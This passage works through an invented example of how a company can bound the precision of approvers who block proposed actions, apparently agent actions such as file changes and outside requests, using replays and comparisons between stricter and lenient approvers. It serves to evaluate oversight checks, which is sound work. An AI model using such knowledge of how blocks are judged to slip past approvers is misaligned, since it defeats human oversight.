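Suppose the company can replay 300 of the 900 blocks in the invented example, and reviewers who investigate the context find that 120 of those 300 actions would have caused harm. Block precision is then between 13% (120/900), if the other 600 actions were all harmless, and 80% (720/900), if they were all harmful.

The 40% harm rate (120/300) applies only to the blocked actions that can be replayed, which are mostly changes to files and databases. The other 600 include more messages and requests to outside services, and in this example 150 of them (25%) would have caused harm. The total is therefore 270 harmful actions among the 900 blocks, while applying the 40% rate to all 900 would give 360.

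The range also widens if reviewers can't settle every case. Suppose they can't find out whether anyone needed the affected files in 60 of the 300 replays, and 96 of the other 240 actions prove harmful. Precision is then between 11% and 84%.

Replays are more informative when combined with the comparison between approvers. If stricter approvers block everything that more lenient ones do, as assumed earlier, 72 of the 450 disputed blocks were justified. The other 450 actions, which every approver blocked, have no observed outcomes. If 200 of the 300 replayed actions belong to this always-blocked group, and 90 of those 200 prove harmful, then at least 72 + 90 = 162 of the 900 blocked actions were harmful. If the 250 always-blocked actions that nobody could replay were all harmful too, the total would be 412, which is the maximum.

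| Evidence | Harmful among the 900 blocked | Block precision |
|---|---|---|
| Replays only | 120 to 720 | 13% to 80% |
| Comparison between approvers only | 72 to 522 | 8% to 58% |
| Both | 162 to 412 | 18% to 46% |

The other 100 replays don't narrow the combined range, because they cover disputed actions that the comparison had already accounted for. A company that can run only a limited number of replays should therefore start with the actions that every approver blocks.
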